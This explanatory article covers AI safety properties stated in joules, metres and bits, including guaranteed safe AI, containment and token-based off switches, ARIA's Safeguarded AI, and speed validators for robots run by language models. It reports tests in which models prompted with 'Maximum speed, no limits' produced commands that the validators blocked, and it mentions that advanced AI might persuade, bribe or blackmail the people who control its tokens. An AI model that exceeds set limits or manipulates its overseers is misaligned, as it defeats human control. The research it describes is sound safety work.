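# AI safety properties stated in physical quantities and information flow

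## What is a safety property stated without social concepts?

A safety property stated without social concepts is a rule for an AI system written in terms such as joules, grams, metres, arithmetic operations or bits. It might cap the electricity that a machine draws, or the number of characters it can send in a day. Engineers can check such a rule with instruments, without first settling what counts as harm. Only a small part of AI safety research takes this approach. Much of the field tries to give a system the right goals, or to train it to follow rules that people would endorse, and those rules rely on words such as "harm", "consent" and "deception".

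A safety property is a condition that a system should meet in everything it does. A concept-light property is stated in measurable physical or informational quantities, with few or no social concepts. A concept-laden property requires whoever checks it to decide what counts as harm, a person, a weapon or the like.

Many proposals for concept-light properties belong to a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a wider research agenda, also lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its topics, but says that some of the necessary models are still hard to build.

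### The specification, the world model and the verifier

A guaranteed safe system comes with three parts. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which of the system's effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

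The policy π is the system's way of choosing actions, and m is the world model. Given a state of the world and an action, m returns a set of probability distributions over what may come next, rather than a single distribution, because some uncertainties have no known odds. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no forbidden event occurs. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system passes if the number is in a permissible range.

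*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) contains an example small enough to work through by hand. A car moves along a line, and a controller sets its velocity v at least once every T seconds. The car's position is p, and we can picture a wall at position zero, so a negative velocity carries the car towards the wall.

- The specification is that p stays above zero.
- The world model is that the car holds its velocity between decisions, so that t seconds after a decision it stands at p + tv.
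- The verifier's proof covers any controller that picks only velocities for which p + Tv > 0. Up to the next decision the car's position lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so the car stays clear of the wall, and at the next decision the same argument starts again.

If the car is 10 metres from the wall and the controller makes a decision every half second, it may choose any approach speed under 20 metres per second. At 1 metre, the speed must stay under 2 metres per second. The proof does not depend on how the controller picks v. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, because a small program called a monitor can test each choice against the inequality while the car runs.

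This guarantee holds only relative to the world model. The theorem assumes that the car can change velocity instantly, so it doesn't apply to a car that needs 40 metres to brake. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives an extreme example in which a file containing a correct proof about a bouncing ball is renamed "car". The proof is still valid, but it doesn't make any actual car safer.

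Monitors can catch some of these mismatches. The proofs in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) assume a top speed for obstacles. A monitor checks the speeds the robot measures against that limit and triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping, if an obstacle exceeds it. This helps only if the sensors work and stopping is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would be unsafe.

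They also offer a simple way to discount a guarantee for doubts about its model. If the proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the bound for that hour is about 96 per cent. If ε is one in ten thousand, it falls below 3 per cent. The actual probability may be higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to a crash, but the bound shows how accurate a model must be for a long-running guarantee to be useful.

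### Five properties, from joules to harm

Safety properties range from concept-light to concept-laden. The more someone has to decide, beyond reading instruments, to check whether a property holds, the more concept-laden it is.

| Property | What a check has to measure | What somebody has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Use no more than a set number of joules | Power through every supply line, summed over time | Where the meters sit and what period they cover |
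| Geofence: the hardware stays inside a marked area | The position of the hardware over time | Where the line runs and which parts count as the hardware |
| Leave the room as it was | The state of the room before and after | Which differences count, how large they may be, and what to compare the room with |
| Make no listed pathogen | The sequence or structure of everything the system makes | Which organisms belong on the list and how close a match counts |
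| Do no harm | How each affected person fares, and how that person would have fared otherwise | What faring well is, what level is normal, and whose welfare counts |

The joule limit and the geofence need some decisions too, but an engineer can write those down as coordinates and serial numbers.

Even a rule that sounds just as physical, such as "leave the room as it was", requires somebody to choose which differences matter, because air moves and dust settles, so no room stays exactly the same. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) similarly aims to keep an AI's impact on the world low without spelling out every component of safety. It counts an action as low impact if the difference the action makes is lost in entropy or in some chaotic process. A rule like this also needs a baseline for comparing the system's effects, such as what would happen if the system did nothing.

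A machine can apply "make no listed pathogen" by comparing sequences with a list, but the list records earlier human judgements about disease. Without the word "listed", the property relies far more on such judgements. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a broader version for DNA synthesis, which rejects any sequence that "could be used" to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health. Checking it requires a model that links molecular structure to illness. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells.

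"Do no harm" has formal definitions. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines harm using causal models and a default utility, a number for how well things normally go in the situation at hand. In Dalrymple and colleagues' simplified version, an event causes harm if the outcome it caused is worse than the default and some alternative to the event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a data centre's fans keep a neighbour awake, and her night scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With quieter fans it would have scored 0.9. The fans harmed her if the default is a quiet suburban night, scored at 0.8, but not if it is a night beside a motorway, scored at 0.5. The sound level at her window is the same in both cases, so measuring it cannot show which default is right.

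### Why anyone wants the light end

The plainest reason to avoid social concepts is that "harm" has no precise boundary. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) reports that all the philosophical attempts to define the word have met difficulties, and it repeats a description of the notion as a "Frankensteinian jumble". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and finds no formal definition of the "severe harm" that the argument was meant to exclude. A related Google DeepMind paper places a self-driving car crash below the threshold for severe harm and the permanent destruction of humanity above it, and leaves society to decide the cases in between. Society may well be the right body to decide, but a verifier cannot run until those cases are decided.

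Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further and argues that no system can have a complete specification of harm if harm is defined outside that specification. The argument treats the true concept as a random variable O with entropy H(O), a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the AI's specification as another variable I. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, states that the information O and I share, I(O; I), is strictly less than H(O) whenever the concept is ambiguous or depends on context.

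The theorem's strict inequality depends on the premise that harm is external in a way no specification fully captures, which is close to the conclusion. Uncertainty in O does not produce a gap by itself. A coin toss, for example, has one bit of entropy, and a written record of the toss captures all of it. The mathematics therefore states the worry exactly, but the support for it still has to come from the record of failed definitions.

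One response is to let a machine learn what harm is from examples, or to use a stand-in that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues describe problems with both. A stand-in may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises the stand-in, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If the stand-in were hospital admissions, for example, a system could lower the count by making the hospital harder to reach. Learned definitions have further problems. Most sources of data about human preferences fit several different sets of preferences, even with unlimited data. People also typically cannot read the learned model, so they cannot inspect it beforehand to find the new cases where it may fail.

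A physical limit also does not require the AI to share human concepts. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. If an AI has no internal categories that match "injury" or "harm", its makers cannot simply give it that law. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for categories the AI does have that connect suitably with human flourishing, and working from those. Finding and using such categories would take research, but a physical limit works without them. Young compares physical bounds on a machine's speed, force and reach with a circuit breaker, which trips on current whatever the software is doing. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make a similar claim about proof, that no system can do what is provably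 impossible, however intelligent it is.

Stating a safety property in physical terms also reduces what the world model has to cover, since it needs only the effects relevant to the specification. A joule limit requires a model of cables, meters and stored energy, while "do no harm" requires a model of people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

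Safety properties stated without social concepts cover only part of safety. The same authors rank kinds of specification from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide. They put hand-written specifications of limited, tractable properties at level 3 and hand-written specifications of comprehensive safety at level 6.

### The system boundary

Every limit of this kind requires a system boundary, which is the definition of what is inside the AI system and what counts as leaving it. For example, a limit in joules is meaningless unless someone specifies which cables it covers.

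*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the agentic framework as a software boundary. This framework is the ordinary program that carries out an AI model's requests to send a message, delete a file or make a payment. Moon and Varshney assume nothing about the model, so it may return any action of the types the framework accepts. They prove that the framework still lets through only the effects that a written policy allows. Their machine-checked proofs cover PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework.

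The method works for "boundary-enforceable" properties, such as a ban on unauthorised network traffic. It does not cover truthfulness or non-deception, because those depend on what a message means. The guarantee also assumes "effect exclusivity", which means that every effect the AI can have on the outside passes through the interface that the proof describes. A fault in the operating system or the hardware can make that assumption false even though the proof is still valid.

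Limiting what a system does is therefore different from limiting what happens as a result. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications over inputs and outputs, which a verifier can check without a world model, from specifications over inputs and outcomes, which require one. For example, a counter can establish that a message contained 400 bits, but not whether somebody fell ill after acting on it.

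Whether a property concerns an outcome or an output is independent of how much it relies on social concepts. "Keep the river below the outlet under 25 degrees" is purely physical but concerns an outcome, while "Send no insults" concerns an output but is thoroughly social. The easiest properties to check use few social concepts and can be enforced at the boundary.

### A sealed enzyme laboratory

We can compare the limits using one imaginary system, a data centre that draws 10 megawatts. An AI system inside it designs new enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living cells and in products such as detergents. One robotic bench makes and tests small samples. The data centre's only network connection is a text line that carries reports out to the operators and instructions back in.

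The system boundary runs along the outer wall. The computers, the software, the bench and its stores are inside. The operators, the power grid and any sample that has passed through the delivery hatch are outside. Electricity, cooling water, supplies, samples and text cross the boundary by design. Heat and noise cross it too, and a proof about the boundary covers them only if its description of the boundary includes them.

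Here is one limit of each kind, with illustrative numbers:

- Energy: the site draws at most 10 megawatts from the grid at any moment, or 864 gigajoules over a full day.
- Matter: at most 10 grams of material leave through the hatch each week.
- Distance: no part of the robotic bench moves more than 2 metres from the bench's centre.
- Computing: the processors perform at most 10²³ arithmetic operations a day.
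- Reversibility: at any moment the operators can return the bench room to its recorded morning state within one hour, using stock kept on site.
- Bits: the text line carries at most 10,000 bits a day to the operators. That is about 1,250 characters of plain text, or some 200 English words. An enzyme 300 amino acids long, built from the usual 20 kinds, takes roughly 1,300 bits to write down, so seven new designs fit into a day's allowance.

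## What do the provably safe systems agendas propose to bound?

Physical barriers for dangerous machines were proposed long before anyone planned to prove that such barriers hold. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that build objects molecule by molecule, proposed that researchers experiment with them in sealed laboratories. Information could leave such a laboratory but matter could not, and an attempt to break in would destroy the contents. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described similar barriers for an AI. Physical containment stops the AI from affecting the world except through a few chosen channels, and informational containment restricts what may pass through them. The enzyme laboratory has both, with a wall around it and a text line limited to 10,000 bits a day.

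In addition to containment, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that dangerous equipment operate only after a small, trusted checker has confirmed a mathematical proof that the operation meets a written specification. The specification determines what is bounded, and their examples range from the location of a chip to the safety of a new biological design.

### Proofs, hardware, keys and tokens

The plan starts from the premise that no intelligence, however great, can prove a false theorem or break the laws of physics. It also relies on proofs being easy to check, even when they are hard to find. For example, MetaMath, a system for writing mathematics that a computer can verify line by line, has a checker of about 300 lines of code. People can therefore let an untrusted AI search for a proof, because they need to trust only the checker and the specification.

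Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, puts this into practice. A program arrives with a proof that it satisfies a specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. In the enzyme laboratory, the program that moves the robotic bench could carry a proof that it never commands a position more than 2 metres from the bench's centre. An AI could write both the program and the proof. People would keep control of the specification, with AI help.

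Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of this code will not be a neural network, because networks' inner workings are too messy to verify. Networks would do the learning, and AI tools would then turn what the networks had learned into ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can write out its own knowledge as code, which would be late for a safety measure, but they hope that a second AI with full access to the network could extract the knowledge instead. A network also has to run during training, before anyone can extract anything from it, so hardware that runs only proven code would need either an exemption for training or a proof that nothing can escape from a training run.

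A proof check in software is easy to remove, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose building it into hardware. Provably compliant hardware can act only after checking the action against a formal specification. They would place such checks at every step toward a biological attack. Design software would release only designs proven safe for humans, data centres would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would work only with proofs of safety.

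An attacker might open the device and cut out the check. Sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields would detect the intrusion, and the device would erase its cryptographic keys, the secret numbers it uses to identify itself to other machines. Without keys, a chip could no longer get permission to run. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that some devices should also destroy dangerous chemicals or biological material, much as Drexler's laboratories would. But anyone who only wants to disable the equipment can do so by disturbing it. Tegmark and Omohundro list proving that the sensors catch every physically possible attack as an open problem. Whether physical proofs can hold for real devices at all is a separate question.

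Cryptographic tokens can also limit computing. A chip would need a steady supply of them to keep working, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to Anthony Aguirre. If each token allows 10²⁰ operations, issuing a thousand tokens a day enforces the enzyme laboratory's daily limit of 10²³. If unspent tokens expire after an hour, the operators can shut down the site within an hour by issuing no more. Biologists use a similar safeguard when they breed dangerous bacteria to depend on a rare chemical, so that any that escape soon die. The tokens work as an off switch only while the people who issue them are willing to stop, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

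They also argue that provable safety is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this theorem and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable AI may find it.

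That inference needs axioms that describe the machine completely. If the axioms leave out a bolt that holds the laboratory's hatch shut, the samples may stay inside even though no proof exists that they will. Even when a proof exists, nobody may be able to find it. A memory of only 300 bits has more states than the observable universe has atoms, so checking them one by one is hopeless. A missing proof is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the machine has a flaw.

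### Which specifications avoid social concepts

The same machinery could enforce very different rules. Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's example rules can be checked with only a clock or a position sensor, while others depend on judgements about people and their purposes.

| Specification | What the equipment would check | Social concept involved |
|---|---|---|
| Geofenced AI: the hardware runs only in permitted places | Position from a satellite navigation module | None |
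| "Mortal" AI: the program stops on a set date | A clock in the hardware | None |
| Throttled AI: the chip stops without tokens | The number and age of its tokens | None |
| No access to a computer without valid credentials | A key or password | Little, once somebody has decided who gets credentials |
| Least privilege: a program gets only the information and resources it needs for its legitimate purpose | The permissions each program holds | Which purposes are legitimate |
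| A DNA synthesiser that makes no pathogens | The sequence somebody has ordered | What counts as a pathogen |
| A social media account that belongs to a human | Some proof of humanness | What makes an account human, for instance if its owner pastes in an AI's words |

The specifications that rely on the fewest concepts are also narrow. Tegmark and Omohundro propose geofencing to guarantee that AI hardware doesn't spread. It could do that well, but a chip inside the fence can still compute anything. At the other extreme, they suggest that the system's highest rules might encode basic human values. They leave open which of the many proposed principles for AI, from Asimov's laws onwards, anyone could make precise enough to enforce.

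Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several of the same examples as early projects because they need no complex specification. Their list includes geofences, expiry dates, throttles and DNA synthesisers that cannot make "certain pathogens". The word "certain" limits the restriction to particular pathogens, as "listed" does in the rule against making listed pathogens.

### How much safety a specification would bring

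The full ranking of specifications by Dalrymple and colleagues, which assumes that each kind works as intended, runs as follows:

- Level 0: there is no specification.
- Level 1: human judges assess the system by intuition and preference.
- Level 2: the specification is in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal specifications of limited, tractable properties.
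- Level 4: the specification is in logic, but neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts.
- Level 5: AI writes the parts of the specification, and people audit all of them.
- Level 6: people write formal specifications of comprehensive safety.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that humans might want, in every context.

Energy caps, geofences and bit limits belong at level 3. These limited properties are more likely to succeed than those at higher levels, which the scale does not measure. Dalrymple and colleagues also grade world models. At the top of that scale, the system needs no world model because its specification holds in all possible worlds. A limit on outgoing bits comes close to this, since a counter can enforce it whatever the outside world is like. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers might treat sensors that rigorously, but not social phenomena.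 Moving a specification from level 3 to level 6 would therefore probably mean relying on a weaker world model.

They also discuss "conservative" safety predicates. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of a system. A conservative one is meant to guarantee that the system is safe if it is true, but the system may still be safe if it is false. One of their examples is that an AI has no incentive to influence any part of the external world. In the enzyme laboratory, a rule that no material may ever leave would keep in a newly made pathogen, but also every harmless enzyme.

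Conservative predicates are designed to flag every harmful system, even if they also flag some harmless ones. Someone still has to show that the predicate is sufficient, meaning that no system that satisfies it can cause harm. The people who choose the predicate therefore have to apply the concept of harm, even though the machine never does.

Most limits in metres, joules or bits are not enough by themselves to ensure safety. For example, a chip can stay inside its geofence and still send out plans for a weapon. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this with predicates that make a system safer without ensuring safety. Dalrymple has also conjectured that some set of prohibitions people can understand would be enough to avoid existential catastrophe, which he calls the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis".

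### The "harmful virus" objection

Critics of provably safe AI doubt that anyone can write specifications that depend on high-level concepts. To prove that an AI will never help terrorists spread a harmful virus, for example, someone must first express that requirement as a formal predicate on the program's inputs and outputs. "Virus" is hard to define in those terms, and "terrorist" and "help" are harder.

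Even for a concept as familiar as "dog", nobody knows how to write down the function that takes a photograph's pixel values and returns the probability that it shows one. The best candidate we have is a neural network trained on pictures of dogs. If we use that network as the specification, we can prove that another program agrees with it, but we still have to trust that the network classifies dogs correctly.

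Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety can achieve a great deal with properties that are easy to specify, especially in cybersecurity. In online discussion of the proposal, Omohundro made the stronger claim that coarse constraints suffice to prevent existentially bad outcomes. His examples include programs that never expose private information or write outside their allotted memory, and vehicles that never crash into things. He expects the first rules for high-risk sites to be machine-checkable versions of rules people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories. More refined rules could come later.

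This reply assumes that every route to catastrophe passes through equipment that somebody has thought to protect. Omohundro's list of dangerous technologies includes DNA synthesisers, nuclear weapons, military hardware and drones that can disperse dangerous payloads. He agrees that working out the full list, and the rules for each item, is a large task. If the list omits one route, proofs about the others do not block it. Every manufacturer must also build in the checks, because an attacker needs only one DNA synthesiser without them.

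The reply also assumes that dangerous actions differ from useful ones in some coarse way. Crashes do, because a collision shows up in the positions of two objects. The difference can be much finer in the enzyme laboratory, where a tube of detergent enzyme and a tube of toxin may weigh the same and come off the same bench after the same amount of computing. The program that designed the toxin may have no memory errors. A coarse rule that bans all deliveries would stop the toxin, but also the detergent enzyme. Stopping only the toxin requires specifying what makes a molecule harmful, and the objection was that nobody can do this formally.

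### Limits on speed, force and reach

Young proposes building the bounds on speed, force and reach into a robot's hardware, so that they hold even if an attacker takes over its software. For example, an arm's motor could be too weak to crush a hand. The proposal suits robots much better than systems that act by sending text, which exert no force to limit.

Young's framework is still conceptual. One plan for testing it is to map, with robotics laboratories, which safety limits of existing robots depend on physical parts and which depend only on software. It is also an open question whether a cap on force would reduce the number of ambiguous cases the software has to handle.

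To show why software needs this backstop, Young considers a system that has to check whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning under a set of constraints. Young proves that even a simplified version of this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The proof converts a standard logic problem into one about ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that existing programs do an excellent job on practical logic problems of this kind. Young's result therefore does not show that checks of ordinary specifications must fail.

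Young derives the claim that no specification I fully captures an ambiguous concept O, or I(O; I) < H(O), from the data processing inequality, together with the premise that harm is external. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. If D is the data that went into the specification, the theorem gives

I(O; I) ≤ I(O; D) ≤ H(O).

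Both inequalities allow equality, so the theorem establishes "at most", not "strictly less". The shortfall H(O) − I(O; I) equals H(O | I), the uncertainty about harm that remains once we know the specification. Young's strict inequality holds exactly when H(O | I) is above zero, which requires a further premise, for example that the data about harm are always incomplete or mistaken.

Suppose O is the correct answer to whether an action harms anyone, with yes and no equally likely, so that H(O) is 1 bit. If the specification can draw only on a recorded judgement that is right nine times in ten, it captures at most about 0.53 bits. The gap comes from errors in the record. Several judgements with independent errors would shrink it, and a record that is always right would leave none, as with the coin toss. A strict inequality also doesn't show how large the gap is, since a billionth of a bit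 would satisfy it.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the gap is large enough to matter. Young proposes estimating the entropy of harm in particular fields by studying how much people disagree about ethical cases, such as which patient to treat first. If people still disagreed widely after receiving more information, that would support the missing premise much better than the theorem does.

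### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to build the tools for guaranteed safety. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, which centred on a "gatekeeper", a process that allows an AI system into use only once a proof about it has passed a check. Roughly human-level AI models would help experts write a specification and a mathematical model of the setting, such as an electricity grid. People would audit every change. Another AI would then search for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit. The deployed system could be a neural network trained to make such proofs easier to find.

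As an example of a specification, Dalrymple gives a formula that amounts to this:

P(somebody comes to harm if the AI acts, and the same person does not if the AI does nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

To evaluate harm, the verifier considers each way that unknowns such as the weather or equipment faults might turn out. For each one, it compares the world model's prediction when the AI is in control with its prediction when the controller does nothing. The calculation is precise, but someone must first define "harm" for each application.

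The specification also treats a scenario with one victim the same as a scenario with a million, although a one-in-10,000 chance might be tolerable for a bruise and intolerable for a pandemic. Comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing can be a poor choice of baseline. Dalrymple was exploring aircraft control as one application, and an autopilot that does nothing may let the aircraft crash. Every passenger then comes to harm in the baseline, so none of them can count as a victim of the AI, however badly it flies. A different baseline, such as a competent human pilot, would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to choose it.

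Dalrymple hoped the programme would help rival AI developers agree to use the most powerful systems only with such guarantees. In his simplified model of their choices, an agreement could hold if the work took less than 15 years and meanwhile produced more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part of the plan, for which it had earmarked £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the abilities the money was meant to develop to arrive without it. ARIA would instead broaden its tools for mathematical modelling and proof from the control of physical systems to include software and computer hardware. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally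 verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

In May 2026, Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18 million to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. She judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. Her example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a "harmful outcome" relative to doing nothing. She notes that as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. The programme also funds research into how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

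The programme can make progress in cybersecurity before anyone settles those questions, because "nobody gets in without a valid key" can be specified without defining harm. The programme's undated web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, has an open call for security software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team of testers attacks each verified system.

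## What can limits on energy, matter, distance and computing rule out?

A physical limit rules out every outcome that would require a machine to exceed it. Control engineers call all the states that a system can reach from a given start under given limits its reachable set. If this set contains no dangerous state, the machine cannot enter one whatever commands it receives, even from an attacker or a badly trained AI.

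We can work out a reachable set by hand when one number x describes the machine. At each step the machine keeps a fraction f of its old x, and the controller adds a push u of at most 1 in either direction:

next x = fx + u.

Suppose x starts at zero, f is 0.5, and each push is between −1 and 1. Each push fades by half at every step, so the pushes can never add up to more than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 in either direction. The reachable set lies between −2 and 2, and halving the largest allowed push halves this range. If f is 0.9, pushes fade more slowly and the limit is 10.

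If f is 1.1, a push grows instead of fading. A push of size 1 becomes about 12,500 after 99 more steps, even if the controller does nothing else. A limit on the controller's pushes therefore limits the result only if the machine does not amplify them.

### Choosing limits for a line of cars

*Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) extends this calculation to machines with many state variables and several actuators, the motors, brakes and valves that a controller acts through. The exact reachable set is too hard to compute, so the paper uses an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that is sure to contain it.

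Let x now be the list of state variables, and let V = xᵀPx measure how far the machine is from its starting state. The matrix P sets the shape of the ellipsoid. There are m actuators, and the input u of actuator i must satisfy uᵢ² ≤ γᵢ. A computer searches for a P such that every possible step obeys

next V ≤ aV + (1 − a)(u₁²/γ₁ + … + uₘ²/γₘ)

for some number a between 0 and 1. Each of the m terms in the second bracket is at most 1, so their sum is at most m. V starts at zero, so at every step the new V is no larger than a weighted average of two numbers that are themselves no larger than m. V can therefore never exceed m. Of all the ellipsoids that pass this test, the method picks the one with the smallest volume.

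Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse. They mark the dangerous states, and the method searches for the loosest actuator limits that keep the ellipsoid away from them. It searches for the loosest because limits of zero would always be safe but would leave the machine unable to do anything. In a small example with two actuators, the hardware allows squared inputs of up to 8 and 10. Excluding one dangerous region lowers these limits to 7.54 and 5.14. Excluding a second region lowers them to 1.77 and 0.76, which leaves the second actuator with just over a quarter of its original input range.

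Kafash and colleagues also simulated three cars driving 1 metre apart at 60 kilometres per hour. Each car has a basic cruise control that measures the distance to its neighbours, and a second controller that exchanges data with the other cars by radio. After 25 seconds, an attacker starts sending false commands through the second controller. When that controller can accelerate or brake the car at up to about 1 metre per second squared, two of the cars crash. The method lowers the second controller's limits to between 0.17 and 0.22 metres per second squared. With these limits, the same attack causes no crash, and within the model no other sequence of radio commands can cause one.

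The drawback is that the cars respond more slowly. If we ignore friction and the basic cruise control, the second controller now needs 12 to 16 seconds to change a car's speed by 10 kilometres per hour, instead of about 3.

Kafash and colleagues say the new limits protect against any attack on sensors or actuators that works through the second controller. The calculation assumes that the basic cruise control works. If an attacker could corrupt that as well, the car would have a different reachable set.

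### Speed, force and pressure near people

The simplest limits on a robot arm are on speed and energy. A mass m moving at speed v carries ½mv² of kinetic energy. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms carries about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second, and 20 joules at 2 metres per second. An 8-fold increase in speed gives a 64-fold increase in energy, so a modest speed cap can remove most of the energy from a collision.

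A speed cap and a time limit together limit how far a robot can travel. A robot that moves at up to 0.25 metres per second for at most a minute travels no more than 15 metres. If its power supply cuts out after that minute, like the expiring hardware in the provably safe systems proposals, the robot cannot reach anyone who stays more than 15 metres from its starting point.

Energy alone does not determine whether a collision hurts, because a sharp tool concentrates the force on a small area. Industrial standards therefore also limit force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, was the usual reference for robots that share a workspace with people for almost a decade. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 incorporates it and requires its method of limiting power and force.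 The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a part of the body that cannot recoil, from transient contact, in which it strikes a part that can move away. A non-binding annex lists pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body, which come from measurements on people rather than from the physics of the robot.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of such limits, explains how pressure becomes force. If the highest acceptable pressure is p and the area of contact is A, the highest acceptable force is Ap. A simple model of a collision then turns the force into a speed. Suppose the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k, and let μ be the effective mass of the robot and the body part together. The kinetic energy ½μv² goes into compressing the spring, which stores F²/2k at its peak force F. Setting the two equal gives

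highest speed = Ap/√(μk).

The permitted speed is therefore proportional to the area of contact, as the review also notes. With illustrative values of 200 newtons per square centimetre for p, 0.6 kilograms for μ and 75,000 newtons per metre for k, a blunt tool that touches one square centimetre of skin may move at about 0.94 metres per second, while a screwdriver whose tip touches a tenth of that area may move at about 0.09 metres per second.

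A fixed speed cap is therefore safe only for the tools its designers had in mind. If an AI can choose what its robot picks up, the cap must either be low enough to be safe with the sharpest object within reach or change whenever the robot changes tools.

### Robots run by language models

Several research groups now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose a robot's actions. The model may not follow a written instruction to move slowly, so these groups put the speed limit in separate software between the model and the motors.

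*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit on a small wheeled robot with four language models. A validator program checks every command before the robot receives it. It allows speeds of up to 1 metre per second and turns of up to 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second. It completely blocks any command that exceeds either limit and returns the reason to the model, so that the model can try a different command. The researchers gave each model ten prompts, such as "Maximum speed, no limits", ten times each.

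| Model | Prompts that led to a blocked command, out of 100 | Typical size of a speed violation, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 1.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 1.57 |

Cardenas and colleagues report that the robot carried out none of the forbidden commands, but they counted a prompt as a violation only if the validator had blocked something. Their count would therefore have left out any forbidden command the validator missed. Comparing the robot's measured speed with the limit would be a stronger test. The results are better evidence of how often models generate commands for forbidden speeds, and so of why the limit should not depend on the model's compliance.

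Telling the model about the limits still helps. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.2, 12 per cent of prompts led to a blocked command when the instructions left out the numerical limits, and 9 per cent did when the instructions included them. With ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the figures were 22 and 14 per cent. The validator enforced the same limits in every case.

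A speed check also has to cover every route to the motors. A robot may accept movement commands through several channels, and some settings can change how it interprets a command. Cardenas and colleagues therefore let the model use only a short list of approved channels and block changes to settings. They describe these limits as enforced rules rather than formal safety certificates. The limits alone do not prevent collisions, and the robot can do damage at a permitted speed. The models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average to produce each command. A robot moving at the speed limit could therefore travel about 2 metres before the model reacted to a person stepping in front of it, so faster controllers have to handle such cases.

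*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that limits how far a robot can move. The filter measures the free space around the robot just before each move. If the model commands a 2-metre move forward and only 1.2 metres are safe, the filter shortens the move. The model cannot skip this step. The paper leaves force limits and safety around people as open problems.

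*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks position, speed, acceleration and the duration of each command. It also rejects commands containing a value that is infinite or "not a number", a code that computers use for undefined results. This matters because "not a number" is never greater than anything, so a program that blocks only speeds greater than 1 would let it through. If the software fails, the robot's own limits on its joints, speed and motors still apply, and those limits always take precedence over the software.

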